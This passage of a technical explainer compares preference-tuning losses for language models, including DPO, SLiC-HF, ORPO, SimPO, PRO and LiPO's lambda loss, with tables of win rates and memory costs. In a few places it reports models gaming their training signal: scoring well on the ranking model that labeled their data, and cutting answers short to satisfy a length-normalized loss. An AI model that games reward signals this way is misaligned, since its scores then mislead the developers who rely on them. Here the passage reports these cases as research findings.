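For example, suppose only two texts are possible. The starting model gives a probability of 0.8 to text A, which has a reward of 0, and 0.2 to text B, which has a reward of 1. With β at 1, the optimal model gives A about 0.60 and B about 0.40. With β at 0.25, the reward counts for more, and the model gives A 0.07 and B 0.93.

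Taking logarithms and rearranging expresses the reward in terms of the optimal model:

r(x, y) = β log(π_best(y | x) / π_start(y | x)) + β log Z(x)

In the usual model of human choices, the probability that people prefer y₊ to y₋ is σ(r(x, y₊) − r(x, y₋)). The Z terms cancel in this difference because both texts have the same input. Replacing π_best with the model in training gives the DPO loss:

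−log σ(β log(π(y₊ | x) / π_start(y₊ | x)) − β log(π(y₋ | x) / π_start(y₋ | x)))

DPO's score for a text is therefore β times the change in the text's log-likelihood since the start of training. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls this log ratio an implicit reward model because it plays the role of the separately trained reward model in RLHF.

### What the starting model changes in the score

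*Why Alignment Must Precede Distillation* (2025) splits the quantity inside DPO's σ into two parts:

β log(π(y₊ | x) / π(y₋ | x)) + β log(π_start(y₋ | x) / π_start(y₊ | x))

The first part is the gap that SLiC's rank loss uses, multiplied by β. The second is a constant for each pair that depends only on the starting model. DPO therefore resembles a rank loss with a separate margin for each pair.

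In the earlier four-candidate example, the best text, A, starts with a log-likelihood of −12 and B with −10. If training brings both to −11, the gap used in SLiC's rank loss is 0, and with a margin β of 1 the loss is still 1. DPO scores each text by its change from the starting model. A has risen by 1 and B has fallen by 1, so their scores differ by 2 times DPO's own β in A's favor. A model can therefore do well on DPO's loss without ranking the two texts correctly by likelihood, which helps explain the poor ranking scores of preference-trained models described at the start.

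Including the starting model in DPO's score also doesn't prevent the drift described above. If two compared texts share an opening and its probability falls, both log ratios fall by the same amount and the loss stays the same. DPO's derivation guarantees a balance between reward and KL only at the exact optimum, and only if the comparisons cover all the texts the model might write. Real datasets cover few of them, so the likelihoods of both the preferred and the rejected text can fall during training.

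Some developers therefore add a cross-entropy term to the DPO loss, as SLiC-HF does to its own loss. *RbtAct* (2026), which trains a model to write peer-review comments that authors will act on, gives this term a small weight and uses the preferred comment in each pair as the target, much as SLiC-HF uses the best candidate.

### A hinge loss measured from the starting model

DPO differs from SLiC in two ways at once: it uses a logistic loss instead of a hinge, and it measures likelihoods relative to the starting model. Liu, Zhao and colleagues separated the two changes by putting DPO's log ratios into a hinge loss:

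max(0, 1 − γ × [log(π(y₊ | x) / π_start(y₊ | x)) − log(π(y₋ | x) / π_start(y₋ | x))])

The loss reaches zero when the gap in log-probability between the better text and the worse one has grown by 1/γ since the start of training. The paper sets γ to 0.05, so the gap must grow by 20. SLiC's ordinary hinge with the same γ requires a final gap of 20, whatever the gap was at the start.

They trained models with both hinge losses and with the DPO loss, using direct pairs, sample-and-rank pairs and pairs from rejection sampling. The table gives win rates against reference texts, as judged by PaLM 2-L. For news, all the models applied preferences learned from Reddit summaries to CNN/DailyMail articles, without training on any news summaries written or rated by people.

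| Task | Training pairs | Ordinary hinge | Normalized hinge | DPO loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit summaries | Direct | 60.54% | 66.63% | 67.72% |
| | Sample-and-rank | 67.34% | 68.46% | 69.02% |
| | Rejection sampling | 69.26% | 70.84% | 71.86% |
| Assistant dialogue | Direct | 15.69% | 22.89% | 24.01% |
| | Sample-and-rank | 30.66% | 35.96% | 39.56% |
| | Rejection sampling | 32.56% | 38.58% | 40.98% |
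| News summaries | Direct | 33.63% | 33.91% | 37.36% |
| | Sample-and-rank | 33.21% | 40.63% | 38.63% |
| | Rejection sampling | 35.46% | 42.18% | 39.71% |

Normalizing by the starting model helped in all nine comparisons, by 0.3 to 7.4 points. Replacing the normalized hinge with DPO's logistic loss made a smaller and less consistent difference, and human raters did not clearly prefer either loss. Most of DPO's advantage over SLiC's hinge in this experiment therefore seems to come from normalizing by the starting model, not from the shape of the loss.

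The ranking model's results were different for both kinds of summary. On Reddit with sample-and-rank pairs, for example, the ordinary hinge scored higher, by 90.15% to 88.04%. Liu, Zhao and colleagues interpret this as reward hacking, meaning that the model trained with the ordinary hinge learned to score well on the ranking model that had labeled its training pairs. That is plausible, but the raters did not see any output from the ordinary hinge, so the case for normalization depends on PaLM 2-L's evaluations.

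Length may be part of the explanation. The ordinary hinge on raw likelihoods requires a larger gain when the better text is the longer one, because longer texts usually start with a lower likelihood. The normalized hinge requires a gain of 20 whichever text is longer. Judges trained on human comparisons may favor the long texts that the ordinary hinge encourages.

### Losses without a starting model

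Using the starting model takes less computation in DPO than in SLiC's KL term. DPO needs only the starting model's log-likelihood for each text, which a developer can compute once and store. But the starting model's mistakes then become part of the training target, because its log-likelihoods set the offset for each pair. Several later methods leave the starting model out of the loss.

ORPO combines supervised fine-tuning and preference training in one objective, which *Deep Reinforcement Learning* classes as reference-free. It adds a pair loss to the cross-entropy of the preferred text:

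cross-entropy(y₊) − λ × log σ(log(odds(y₊) / odds(y₋)))

The odds are p / (1 − p), where p is the geometric mean of the text's token probabilities. If p is 0.6 for the better text and 0.5 for the worse one, the odds are 1.5 and 1, and the pair loss is −log 0.6, or 0.51. The full objective is close to SLiC-HF's, but it replaces the hinge with a logistic loss and uses the preferred text as the cross-entropy target.

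SimPO has no anchoring term at all. It compares length-normalized log-likelihoods and requires a fixed gap between them. In the RefAlign experiments described earlier, SimPO beat DPO with both Mistral and Llama-3, while SLiC-HF, which also doesn't use the starting model, did worse than both. A method can therefore do well without the starting model, but SimPO also differs from DPO in its length normalization and margin, so the comparison can't show which change helped.

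In *REFA*, their work on a reference-free method, Gupta, Madhavan and colleagues found that models trained with length normalization can satisfy the loss by cutting low-quality answers short instead of learning what is wrong with their content. Later tokens are often easier to predict, so a shortened answer can have a lower average log-likelihood. REFA counters this by controlling the probability of the token that ends a text.

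Other recent methods keep the starting model but use it differently. *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF* (He et al., 2026) combines two restraints, one against reward hacking and one against unstable updates, into a weighted supervised fine-tuning loss. This loss outperformed RLHF and online preference learning in the paper's experiments. KTO also keeps the starting model in its loss, but learns from single texts marked as desirable or undesirable instead of from pairs.

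### Other divergences

RLHF and DPO both use the reverse KL, which makes it hard to teach a model to do anything that the starting model almost never does. In the formula for π_best, the starting probability multiplies the effect of the reward, so a text with a starting probability of zero stays at zero however high its reward. A text that starts out a million times less likely than another needs a reward advantage of 13.8β to become equally likely. Forward KL removes this strict barrier, but according to *Why Alignment Must Precede Distillation*, developers rarely use it at scale because it is unstable and has high variance.

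*Game-Theoretic Regularized Self-Play Alignment of Large Language Models* (Tang et al., 2025) compared forward and reverse KL in self-play, where a model repeatedly trains on comparisons between its own answers. With Mistral 7B Instruct, forward KL shortened the answers, while reverse KL markedly raised the ordinary win rate. A mixture of the two made the answers more varied and raised the length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 to 35.44%, compared with 28.53% for self-play without regularization.

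That gain is much larger than the fraction of a ROUGE point that either term added in SLiC. The two gains are measured differently, but the training also differs. SLiC makes one pass over candidates from a fixed starting model, while self-play repeatedly builds on its own changes, which gives the model more chance to drift. A developer who plans several rounds of calibration therefore has more reason to use a KL term, and to measure it on newly generated text as well as on the references.

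## Losses for longer ranked lists

A comparison of two answers has only two possible outcomes, while a full ranking of eight answers is one of 40,320 possible orders and determines the preferred answer in all 28 pairs. The ranking also shows each answer's position, whereas a single comparison doesn't show whether the two answers were the best or the worst of the eight. Position matters because a model usually writes only one text per input, so it mainly needs to learn which candidate should rank first. Ranking several answers together also saves people effort, since they can read the prompt once for all of them.

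### Pointwise, pairwise and listwise losses

A search engine must similarly put the documents most relevant to a query first. Learning-to-rank methods train a model to score each document, then sort the documents by score. In LiPO, Liu, Qin and colleagues apply these methods to language models by treating the prompt as the query and the candidates as the documents. Each candidate i has a quality label ψᵢ between 0 and 1. Its score sᵢ is the one DPO uses, β times the change in its log-likelihood since the start of training.

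Ranking losses fall into three types. A pointwise loss compares each candidate's score with its own label, for example through the squared difference (ψᵢ − sᵢ)². A pairwise loss depends on the gap between two scores. A listwise loss depends on the whole list, so the gradient for one candidate's score can change when a third candidate's score changes.

### Every pair in the list

The simplest way to use a ranking is to apply a pair loss to every pair in it:

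hinge = Σ max(0, 1 − (sᵢ − sⱼ))

logistic = Σ log(1 + exp(−(sᵢ − sⱼ)))

Both sums run over all pairs in which i has the higher label. With two candidates, the hinge version is the normalized hinge from the previous section and the logistic version is DPO.

Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *RRHF*, used an even simpler hinge. They scored each answer by its length-normalized log-likelihood p and minimized the sum of max(0, p(worse) − p(better)). With no margin, a pair adds nothing to the loss once the better answer scores even slightly higher. They left out BRIO's margins because margins take time to tune and the results were good without them. They also added the cross-entropy of the best answer, with the same weight as the ranking loss. Weights of 10 and 100 on the ranking loss, as in BRIO, did worse in early tests.

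Yuan and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter models on Anthropic's assistant conversations, using four answers from the model and two from the dataset for each prompt. With randomly sampled answers, training raised the average reward from −1.18 to −0.96. Picking the best of four answers from the model before this training gave −0.97. They conclude that the method teaches a model to write a single answer about as good as the best of several it samples. The same reward model ranked the answers and measured the result, but human raters also judged a version of the method about equal to PPO, preferring it in 27 comparisons and PPO in 25, with 48 ties.

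All-pairs losses use the whole ranking but treat every part of it the same. At the same gap, they penalize confusing the best answer with the second-best as much as confusing the seventh with the eighth.

### The probability of a ranking

The Plackett-Luce model describes a ranking as a series of choices. Someone picks the best of all the candidates, then the best of those that remain, and so on. If the candidates are numbered from best to worst, the probability of the ranking is

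P(ranking) = Π exp(sₖ) / (exp(sₖ) + exp(sₖ₊₁) + … + exp(s_K)), multiplied over k = 1 to K

The list likelihood loss is the negative logarithm of this product. With two candidates, it is also the same as the logistic pair loss.

In the earlier example, scores of 0, 2, 1 and −3 for candidates A, B, C and D would have the same gaps as their log-likelihoods. With these scores, the model picks A first with a probability of 9%, then B from the remaining three with 73%, and then C over D with 98%. The correct ranking therefore has a probability of 6.4% and a loss of 2.75. The first choice accounts for 2.41 of that loss, because A is the candidate the model misplaced.

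*Preference Ranking Optimization for Human Alignment* (Song, Yu and colleagues, 2023) builds its method, PRO, on this likelihood. Like RRHF, PRO uses length-normalized log-likelihoods and adds the cross-entropy of the best answer. One version also divides each log-likelihood by a temperature that shrinks as the gap in reward scores grows, so a much worse answer receives a heavier penalty than a slightly worse one.

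They trained LLaMA-7B on the same kind of conversations and scored its answers from 0 to 100 with a reward model that had not ranked the training data.

| Answers per prompt | RRHF | DPO | PRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two, from the dataset | 52.25 | 52.75 | 55.35 |
| Three, one from Alpaca | 55.39 | 59.27 | 58.72 |
| Three, one from ChatGPT | 63.12 | 64.10 | 67.97 |

PRO's lead over DPO in the first row cannot come from longer rankings, because that row has only two answers. Its length normalization, its cross-entropy term or the absence of a starting model must explain it. With three answers, PRO beat DPO only when the third came from ChatGPT. For every method except DPO, replacing Alpaca's answer with ChatGPT's raised the score by more than adding Alpaca's answer did. For DPO, adding Alpaca's answer raised the score by 6.5 points, and replacing it with ChatGPT's raised it by another 4.8.

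The softmax loss treats the list as a single choice and turns the labels into target shares:

softmax loss = − Σ (ψᵢ / Σ ψₖ) × log(exp(sᵢ) / Σ exp(sₖ))

With labels of 0.9, 0.7, 0.65 and 0.2, the targets are about 37%, 29%, 27% and 8%. The loss is lowest when the candidates' shares match these targets, which put the best candidate only slightly ahead of the next two.

### Lambda weights

LiPO's main proposal is the lambda loss, which multiplies each pair's logistic loss by a weight:

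lambda loss = Σ Δᵢⱼ × log(1 + exp(−(sᵢ − sⱼ)))

Δᵢⱼ = |Gᵢ − Gⱼ| × |1/D(τᵢ) − 1/D(τⱼ)|

Here Gᵢ = 2^ψᵢ − 1 is the candidate's gain, τᵢ is its position in the list sorted by the model's current scores, and D(τ) = log(1 + τ) is a discount for lower positions. The weights come from discounted cumulative gain (DCG), a standard measure of search result quality that sums Gᵢ / D(τᵢ) over the list. A good document counts for more near the top, where users look first. The lambda weight is how much DCG would change if the two candidates swapped positions.

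In the four-candidate example, the labels rank A first, but the model ranks the candidates B, C, A, D. With base-2 logarithms, the gains and discounts are as follows.

| Candidate | Label | Gain | Model's position | 1/D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.866 | 3 | 0.500 |
| B | 0.70 | 0.625 | 1 | 1.000 |
| C | 0.65 | 0.569 | 2 | 0.631 |
| D | 0.20 | 0.149 | 4 | 0.431 |

The next table gives the weight of each pair and the strength of its push on the two scores, with and without the weight.

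| Pair | Difference in gain | Difference in 1/D | Lambda weight | Push, unweighted | Push, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 0.242 | 0.500 | 0.121 | 0.881 | 0.106 |
| A over C | 0.297 | 0.131 | 0.039 | 0.731 | 0.028 |
| A over D | 0.717 | 0.069 | 0.050 | 0.047 | 0.002 |
| B over C | 0.055 | 0.369 | 0.020 | 0.269 | 0.005 |
| B over D | 0.476 | 0.569 | 0.271 | 0.007 | 0.002 |
| C over D | 0.420 | 0.200 | 0.084 | 0.018 | 0.002 |

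A and D differ three times as much in gain as A and B do, but the pair A and D has less than half the weight because of their positions. They are third and fourth in the model's order, where the discount hardly changes from one place to the next, so swapping them would barely affect DCG. Swapping A and B would move the best candidate from third place to first, raising DCG from 1.481 to 1.601, out of a possible 1.609.

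The pair B over D has the largest weight because swapping them would put the worst candidate on top. But the model already ranks this pair correctly by a wide gap, so the push is tiny. Here the weights mainly affect the two pairs in the wrong order. The push for A over B is 1.2 times as strong as the push for A over C without weights, and 3.7 times as strong with them.

The positions in the lambda loss change as the model learns, which makes the loss listwise even though it is written as a sum over pairs. SLiC's list rank loss also uses positions, but takes them from the fixed quality ranking. Every candidate's score is zero until the model moves away from its starting point, so the lambda loss has no meaningful positions to use at the first training step.

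### LiPO's comparison of losses

Liu, Qin and colleagues trained a 770-million-parameter T5 model with each of seven losses on Reddit summaries and assistant dialogue. Each prompt had eight candidates, labeled by an 11-billion-parameter ranking model. They then used the ranking model and PaLM 2-L as separate judges to compare the trained models' texts with the references. They had also used the ranking model to select the best checkpoint of each run, but PaLM 2-L had no part in the training. The table gives win rates in percent with 95% intervals.

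| Loss | Summaries, ranking model | Summaries, PaLM 2-L | Dialogue, ranking model | Dialogue, PaLM 2-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pointwise, squared error | 49.4 ± 1.2 | 39.9 ± 1.2 | 57.6 ± 1.2 | 22.0 ± 0.9 |
| Pointwise, cross-entropy | 64.1 ± 1.2 | 49.3 ± 1.3 | 71.4 ± 1.1 | 25.7 ± 0.9 |
| Softmax | 75.4 ± 1.0 | 58.6 ± 1.2 | 73.2 ± 1.1 | 28.9 ± 1.0 |
| Hinge, all pairs | 87.2 ± 0.8 | 67.2 ± 1.2 | 89.7 ± 0.7 | 42.1 ± 1.0 |
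| Logistic, all pairs | 88.5 ± 0.7 | 67.1 ± 1.2 | 91.1 ± 0.7 | 44.8 ± 1.0 |
| List likelihood | 88.3 ± 0.8 | 67.1 ± 1.1 | 90.6 ± 0.7 | 43.3 ± 1.0 |
| Lambda | 90.6 ± 0.7 | 68.3 ± 1.1 | 92.6 ± 0.6 | 47.9 ± 1.0 |

The pointwise and softmax losses did much worse than the rest. The pointwise loss is a squared error against labels between 0 and 1, so it is lowest when no score is negative, and training pushes even bad candidates to become more likely than they were at the start. Liu, Qin and colleagues say the softmax loss did poorly because it works best when only a few items in a list have positive labels, as with clicks on search results, whereas most candidates from a fine-tuned model are plausible.

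The lambda loss came first in every column, but the size of its lead on summaries depends on the judge. With the ranking model as judge, it leads the logistic loss by 2.1 points, but that model also produced the labels, which the lambda loss uses more fully than the other losses do. With PaLM 2-L as judge, its lead is about one point and the intervals overlap, while the hinge, logistic and list likelihood losses are tied. On dialogue, the lambda loss has a clear lead of 3.1 points according to PaLM 2-L. The intervals account for variation in the choice of test prompts but not for differences between training runs.

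Human raters compared three of the losses. Three people judged each example, choosing the best answer and rating quality from 1 to 5.

| Task and model size | Loss | Chosen as best | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, 770 million | Logistic | 19% | 3.63 |
| | List likelihood | 16% | 3.67 |
| | Lambda | 40% | 3.80 |
| Dialogue, 770 million | Logistic | 20% | 3.66 |
| | List likelihood | 20% | 3.66 |
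| | Lambda | 27% | 3.72 |
| Summaries, 11 billion | Logistic | 25% | 3.86 |
| | List likelihood | 19% | 3.81 |
| | Lambda | 27% | 3.90 |

The 40% on summaries is the best evidence for the lambda loss, and it is surprising next to PaLM 2-L's near-tie. The other two models may have split the votes of people who liked both, but the lambda model won more votes than the two combined. With an 11-billion-parameter model, the advantage nearly disappeared, at 27% to 25%. In PaLM 2-L's results, the lead on dialogue also fell, from 3.1 points to 1.0 (69.8% against 68.8%), and the lead on summaries was 1.4 points at the larger size.

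Liu, Qin and colleagues also tested the losses on human rankings from OpenAssistant, a public collection of conversations in which volunteers ranked several replies to the same message. They kept the English prompts with exactly three ranked replies, about 2,600 for training and 155 for validation. Because the data contain no scores, they assigned labels of 0.83, 0.50 and 0.17 by rank alone. Judged by PaLM 2-L, the lambda loss had a win rate of 27.1%, the logistic loss 25.5% and the list likelihood 23.5%. With 155 prompts, each figure has a margin of error of about 7 points, and the lambda loss led the logistic loss by two or three prompts. The test shows that the lambda loss works with human rankings that have no scores, but it is too small to show whether that loss works better than the alternatives.

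### How long the list should be

On Reddit summaries, Liu, Qin and colleagues found that most losses did better with lists than with pairs, but only the lambda loss kept improving reliably as the lists grew to eight. In *Ordinal Preference Optimization*, Zhao, Wang and Yin (2024) measured a large gain from longer lists with Mistral 7B. They gave each prompt eight answers scored by a reward model, and averaged win rates against the starting model over four evaluations. The average was 67.4% for DPO on only the best and worst answers, 79.2% for comparing the best answer with each of the other seven, and 78.3% for using all 28 pairs.

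Most of the benefit therefore came from contrasting the best answer with many others. Ranking the lower answers against each other added no measurable benefit. Zhao, Wang and Yin suggest that a single worst answer may be so poor that the model learns little from avoiding it.

Tang and Feng (2025), in *Beyond Pairwise*, found a similar limit with Llama-3 8B Instruct. They generated five answers per prompt and trained on rankings of only the top one, two, three or four. Ranking the top two gave the highest win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, at 53.0%, but the other three settings scored within two points of that. The standard error was 1.7 points, so ranking the lower places brought no detectable benefit. The list likelihood suits these partial rankings because a developer can stop the product after the first few choices.

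Their results conflict with those of Zhao, Wang and Yin on one point. Training DPO on all the pairs implied by each top-two ranking gave worse results than training it on a single pair per prompt (38.5% against 40.2%, or 33.0% against 41.2% after correcting for length). The list likelihood reached 47.7% with the same rankings. Separate pairs repeat the same top answers many times, which may cause overfitting, but neither paper tests this.

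Tang and Feng's best list method beat single-pair DPO by 12.8 points on raw win rate, but by only 0.7 points after correcting for length (41.95% against 41.24%). Much of the raw gain probably comes from longer answers.

### What the comparisons cost

Longer lists take more computation at two stages, one of which is ranking the texts. For the 117,000 Reddit posts, with eight texts each, LiPO's ranking model needs about 3.3 million comparisons to cover all pairs, compared with 0.8 million for a tournament. The ranking model is also 14 times the size of the model being trained. A reward model that scores each text separately would need only eight scores per post. Liu, Qin and colleagues suggested estimating the labels from a subset of the comparisons but did not test this.

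The slowest step in training is running the model on every candidate, which takes the same time whichever list loss is used. Comparing all 28 pairs in a list of eight then adds little arithmetic. *Holistic Utility Preference Learning for Listwise Alignment* (2024) timed several losses on lists of eight with a small model and found 0.28 seconds for PRO and 0.33 for LiPO, with nearly equal memory use. List length affects training time more. Tang and Feng's training took 2.3 hours with two answers per prompt and 3.5 hours with five. A developer with a fixed budget therefore has to choose between longer lists and more prompts, and the gains from length reported above don't account for that choice.

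### Ties

The list likelihood requires a strict order, so equally good candidates have to be ordered arbitrarily. It also ignores the size of the gaps between labels, so it treats labels of 0.99, 0.50 and 0.01 the same as 0.51, 0.50 and 0.49. The lambda loss skips exact ties and gives near-ties little weight. If the candidates' positions are the same in both lists, the weight on the pair made up of the first and last candidates is about 50 times smaller with the closer labels.

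Ties are most common when a program checks the answers. If a model makes eight attempts at a mathematics problem and five are correct, only 15 of the 28 pairs contain a right and a wrong answer. A strict ranking would add 13 arbitrary distinctions. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Pairs*, avoid this with a method called GraphDPO, which groups tied answers and compares each answer only with those in worse groups:

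loss for answer i = −sᵢ + log(exp(sᵢ) + Σ exp(sₖ)), where the sum covers the answers worse than i

Each correct attempt in the example is then compared only with the three wrong ones. All members of a group share the same set of worse answers, so the computation grows in proportion to the number of answers, not the number of pairs.

*On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (2024) extends DPO to learn from ties. It replaces DPO's model of human choice with models that give ties their own probability, so training on a tied pair pulls the two scores together.

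### The lambda loss on newer models

Zhao, Wang and Yin compared the losses again on their lists of eight. The table gives the average win rate over the four evaluations for two model sizes.

| Loss | Qwen2 0.5B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| DPO, one pair | 57.1% | 67.4% |
| Hinge, all pairs | 59.7% | 79.3% |
| Logistic, all pairs | 58.7% | 78.3% |
| List likelihood | 58.2% | 79.4% |
| Lambda | 58.8% | 80.7% |
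| Their own method | 60.2% | 80.9% |

With Mistral, the lambda loss beat the logistic loss by 2.5 points, but three-quarters of that lead comes from MT-bench, which has only 80 prompts. On the two evaluations that used reward models, the lambda loss did slightly worse. With the smaller model, it did worse than the plain hinge loss.

Their own method trains on a smoothed version of DCG, because true DCG changes in jumps and gives no usable gradient. It performed as well as the lambda loss on Mistral. Approximating true DCG more closely usually made the results worse. Replacing the gain 2^ψ − 1 with the label itself made little difference, which is unsurprising because the two are almost proportional for labels between 0 and 1. They differ more in web search, where labels often run from 0 to 4 and the gain from 0 to 15.

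*Holistic Utility Preference Learning for Listwise Alignment* has the clearest independent support for the lambda weights. On assistant dialogue with a 1.8-billion-parameter Qwen1.5 model, GPT-4 chose the lambda model's answers over the dataset's preferred ones 63.0% of the time, compared with 56.2% for the logistic loss on all pairs. The reported spreads were 2.6 and 1.6 points. At 0.5 billion parameters, the gap was 1.7 points, well within the spread. The paper also reports results for Mistral 7B, where the lambda loss beat ordinary DPO by 25.3% to 15.1% on AlpacaEval 2.0 after length correction. But that DPO model was trained on single pairs, so the result could come from the longer lists instead of the weights.

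The same limitation affects the comparison in *Beyond Pairs*, which trained 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 models on eight fresh attempts per problem. The table gives accuracy in percent and its variation over several runs.

| Loss | GSM8K (school mathematics) | MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | APPS (programming) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, best and worst attempt | 87.1 ± 0.8 | 82.7 ± 0.4 | 68.4 ± 1.1 |
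| PRO | 88.8 ± 0.2 | 82.3 ± 1.8 | 68.8 ± 0.4 |
| LiPO | 89.7 ± 0.6 | 85.4 ± 0.3 | 69.0 ± 0.5 |
| GraphDPO | 92.4 ± 0.3 | 87.4 ± 0.2 | 72.9 ± 0.7 |

LiPO did better than the other two established losses on mathematics and matched them on programming. GraphDPO beat all three. Liu, Sun and colleagues credit the way GraphDPO handles tied answers, and say that LiPO pushes such answers into an arbitrary order. But LiPO's formula gives tied pairs no weight, so it doesn't push them into any order. Either their version of LiPO broke the ties first, or GraphDPO did better for some other reason.

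Researchers continue to build on the lambda loss. *Language Chain in Alignment* (2026) uses it to train on ranked answers across several languages, and *Listwise Direct Preference Optimization with Multi-Dimensional Preference Mixing* (2025) notes that list-based training has spread to vision-language models and image generators. But this later work doesn't settle whether the lambda weights help larger models. Tang and Feng trained models of 7 to 9 billion parameters but did not include the lambda loss, and *Beyond Pairs* did not include an all-pairs logistic loss. Among the papers covered here, the largest text model used to compare these two losses directly is still LiPO's 11-billion-parameter T5, where the lambda loss scored 1.0 to 1.4 points higher with PaLM 2-L as the judge. The weights are easy to add for a developer who already has ranked lists with scores, but moving from one pair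 per prompt to several candidates is likely to matter more.

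## How calibration compares with DPO and with reinforcement learning on a reward model

### SLiC-HF against its own baselines

In the four-way test described earlier, crowd workers chose the SLiC-HF summary as the best for 73 of 100 Reddit posts. Three workers judged each post. They saw the summaries in random order and did not know which system had written each one. Zhao and colleagues took the majority choice and averaged the quality ratings.

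The workers also marked whether each summary was factually consistent with the post. They judged 96.56% of the SLiC-HF summaries consistent, compared with 94.85% for each of the two fine-tuned models and 94.16% for the references. With about 300 judgments per system, SLiC-HF's lead over the fine-tuned models is about five judgments. That difference is too small to show that calibration made the summaries more accurate, but calibration did not noticeably reduce their accuracy.

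Length could have inflated the 73%, because the calibrated summaries were about ten words longer than the references. To check this, Zhao and colleagues grouped summaries by length relative to the reference and compared average quality within each group. SLiC-HF still did better than both fine-tuned models, so length alone does not explain its advantage over them.

### SLiC-HF against a PPO model

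Zhao and colleagues did not train a PPO model, because PPO is hard to implement and tune correctly. Instead, they used summaries saved by the 2020 project that had collected the human comparisons. That project's model and reward model each had 6 billion parameters. Crowd workers compared these summaries with those of the 770-million-parameter SLiC-HF models. They also compared the two projects' starting models.

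| SLiC-HF project | 2020 project | Average words | Preferred | Quality (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | Starting model | 23.7 and 24.6 | 56% to 44% | 3.59 and 3.48 |
| Calibrated, reward model as judge | PPO | 38.4 and 33.0 | 56% to 44% | 3.78 and 3.70 |
| Calibrated, ranking model as judge | PPO | 36.9 and 33.0 | 66% to 34% | 3.85 and 3.61 |

Only the last result is statistically significant. If each test used about 100 posts, as the four-way test did, 56% is little more than one standard error from an even split.

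The first row shows that SLiC-HF's starting model already led PPO's starting model by 56% to 44% before any training on preferences. The version calibrated with a reward model led PPO by the same margin, which suggests that calibration and PPO improved their starting models about equally. Only the version calibrated with a ranking model suggests an advantage for calibration, but its summaries were about four words longer than PPO's. When Zhao and colleagues controlled for length, SLiC-HF and PPO did about equally well.

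SLiC-HF also had an 11-billion-parameter judge, almost twice the size of the PPO project's reward model. Zhao and colleagues report that both of their judges were about as accurate as the older reward model, so the size difference matters less than the fact that the PPO summaries were fixed in advance. The SLiC-HF team could try several versions of its own method, but nobody could adjust PPO in response. The tests show that calibration could match a good PPO model from 2020 with a much smaller text generator, but not how it would compare with PPO tuned alongside it.

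### Memory and generation costs

The difference in cost is clearer. PPO usually keeps four models in memory during training:

- the language model in training
- a value model, which estimates from an unfinished text how much reward the finished text will earn
- the reward model
- a copy of the starting model, for the KL penalty.

PPO keeps four models in memory during training. SLiC-HF needs only the policy, because its judge ranks all the candidates before training begins. If every model has 6 billion parameters stored at two bytes each, the weights take 48 GB for PPO and 12 GB for SLiC-HF.

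The fourfold saving applies only to weights. Training also requires memory for the gradients and optimizer data of every trained parameter, and PPO trains both the language model and the value model. A common setup with the Adam optimizer uses about 16 bytes for each trained parameter, including the weight itself, and 2 bytes for each frozen one. PPO would then need about 216 GB for these four models and SLiC-HF about 96 GB, a ratio of 2.25. Neither figure includes the memory for processing the texts.

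The two methods generate similar amounts of text, about 1 million summaries for PPO and 0.8 to 1 million for SLiC-HF. But PPO updates the model after every batch, so it can't start generating the next batch until the update finishes. With 512 summaries per batch, 1 million summaries take about 2,000 successive rounds. SLiC-HF's candidates all come from the same model, so a developer can generate them in parallel on as many machines as they have. The model can also process each post once and reuse the result for all eight candidates, which saves the most computation when inputs are long.

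Training directly on human pairs takes even less compute. DPO needs close to the same compute as SLiC-HF, plus what it takes to calculate the starting model's likelihoods. *SimPO* (Meng, Xia and Chen, 2024) reports that its reference-free method ran about 20% faster and used about 10% less memory than a standard implementation of DPO on eight graphics processors.

Newer reinforcement learning methods have reduced the memory gap. GRPO has no value model, and on tasks with checkable answers a program can replace the reward model. Generating new text during training still takes a lot of computation. In *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (Li, 2026), training a 1.5-billion-parameter model with a form of GRPO took about six times as long as supervised fine-tuning and needed two processors instead of one.

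### Why pairwise signals might help

Zhao and colleagues offered two conjectures about why a simpler method could match PPO. One concerns the information a reward model loses when it scores texts separately even though people judged them in pairs, as described earlier. SLiC-HF can avoid that loss by using a ranking model.

The two comparisons with PPO test this idea best, because people judged them. SLiC-HF beat PPO in 66% of comparisons when it used the ranking model and in 56% when it used the reward model. This difference is in the expected direction, but raters did not compare the two versions of SLiC-HF with each other, and with 100 posts in each test, the difference would be only about one and a half standard errors.

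The conjecture also fits SLiC-HF's own reward model, which uses separate "Good" and "Bad" labels, better than PPO's. Standard reward models train on pairs, though they later score texts one at a time. Training on pairs may explain why the 2020 reward model was about as accurate as SLiC-HF's larger judges.

The other conjecture is about PPO's value model, which has to predict the quality of a summary from its first few words. That would be difficult even for a person, and the value model's errors add noise to PPO's updates. Calibration has no value model. Reinforcement learning without one can test this conjecture, and *RLHF Algorithms Ranked* (Spangher, Pasumarthi and colleagues, 2025) includes such methods in its comparison of 17 algorithms. The study trained 2-billion-parameter Gemma models with these algorithms and used a 7-billion-parameter model to compare the results with the starting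 model.

PPO won 58% of comparisons on Reddit summaries and 59% on assistant dialogue. GRPO won 75% and 68%. REINFORCE, an older algorithm that learns directly from the reward of each finished text, won 64% and 67%. These results fit the idea that value estimates make PPO perform worse, although the algorithms differ in other ways. They also weaken the conclusion that Zhao and colleagues drew from that idea, because a developer can remove the value model without giving up reinforcement learning.

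### SLiC-HF and DPO on the same data

SLiC-HF and DPO belong to the same family of losses, and the survey *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) lists them together. DPO uses the logistic loss, as logistic regression does, and SLiC-HF uses the hinge loss, as support vector machines do.

The two methods also differ in whether they measure likelihoods relative to the starting model. In the 2023 experiments described in the section on KL terms, Liu, Zhao and colleagues found that this difference mattered more than the shape of the loss when PaLM 2-L was the judge. On Reddit summaries, the ordinary hinge scored higher with the ranking model, which they attributed to reward hacking. They also used a second trained judge, based on PaLM 2-S, which had not labeled any of the training pairs. With sample-and-rank pairs, it gave the following win rates.

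| Task | Ordinary hinge | Normalized hinge | DPO loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit summaries | 80.19% | 76.57% | 78.14% |
| Assistant dialogue | 54.55% | 56.55% | 58.65% |

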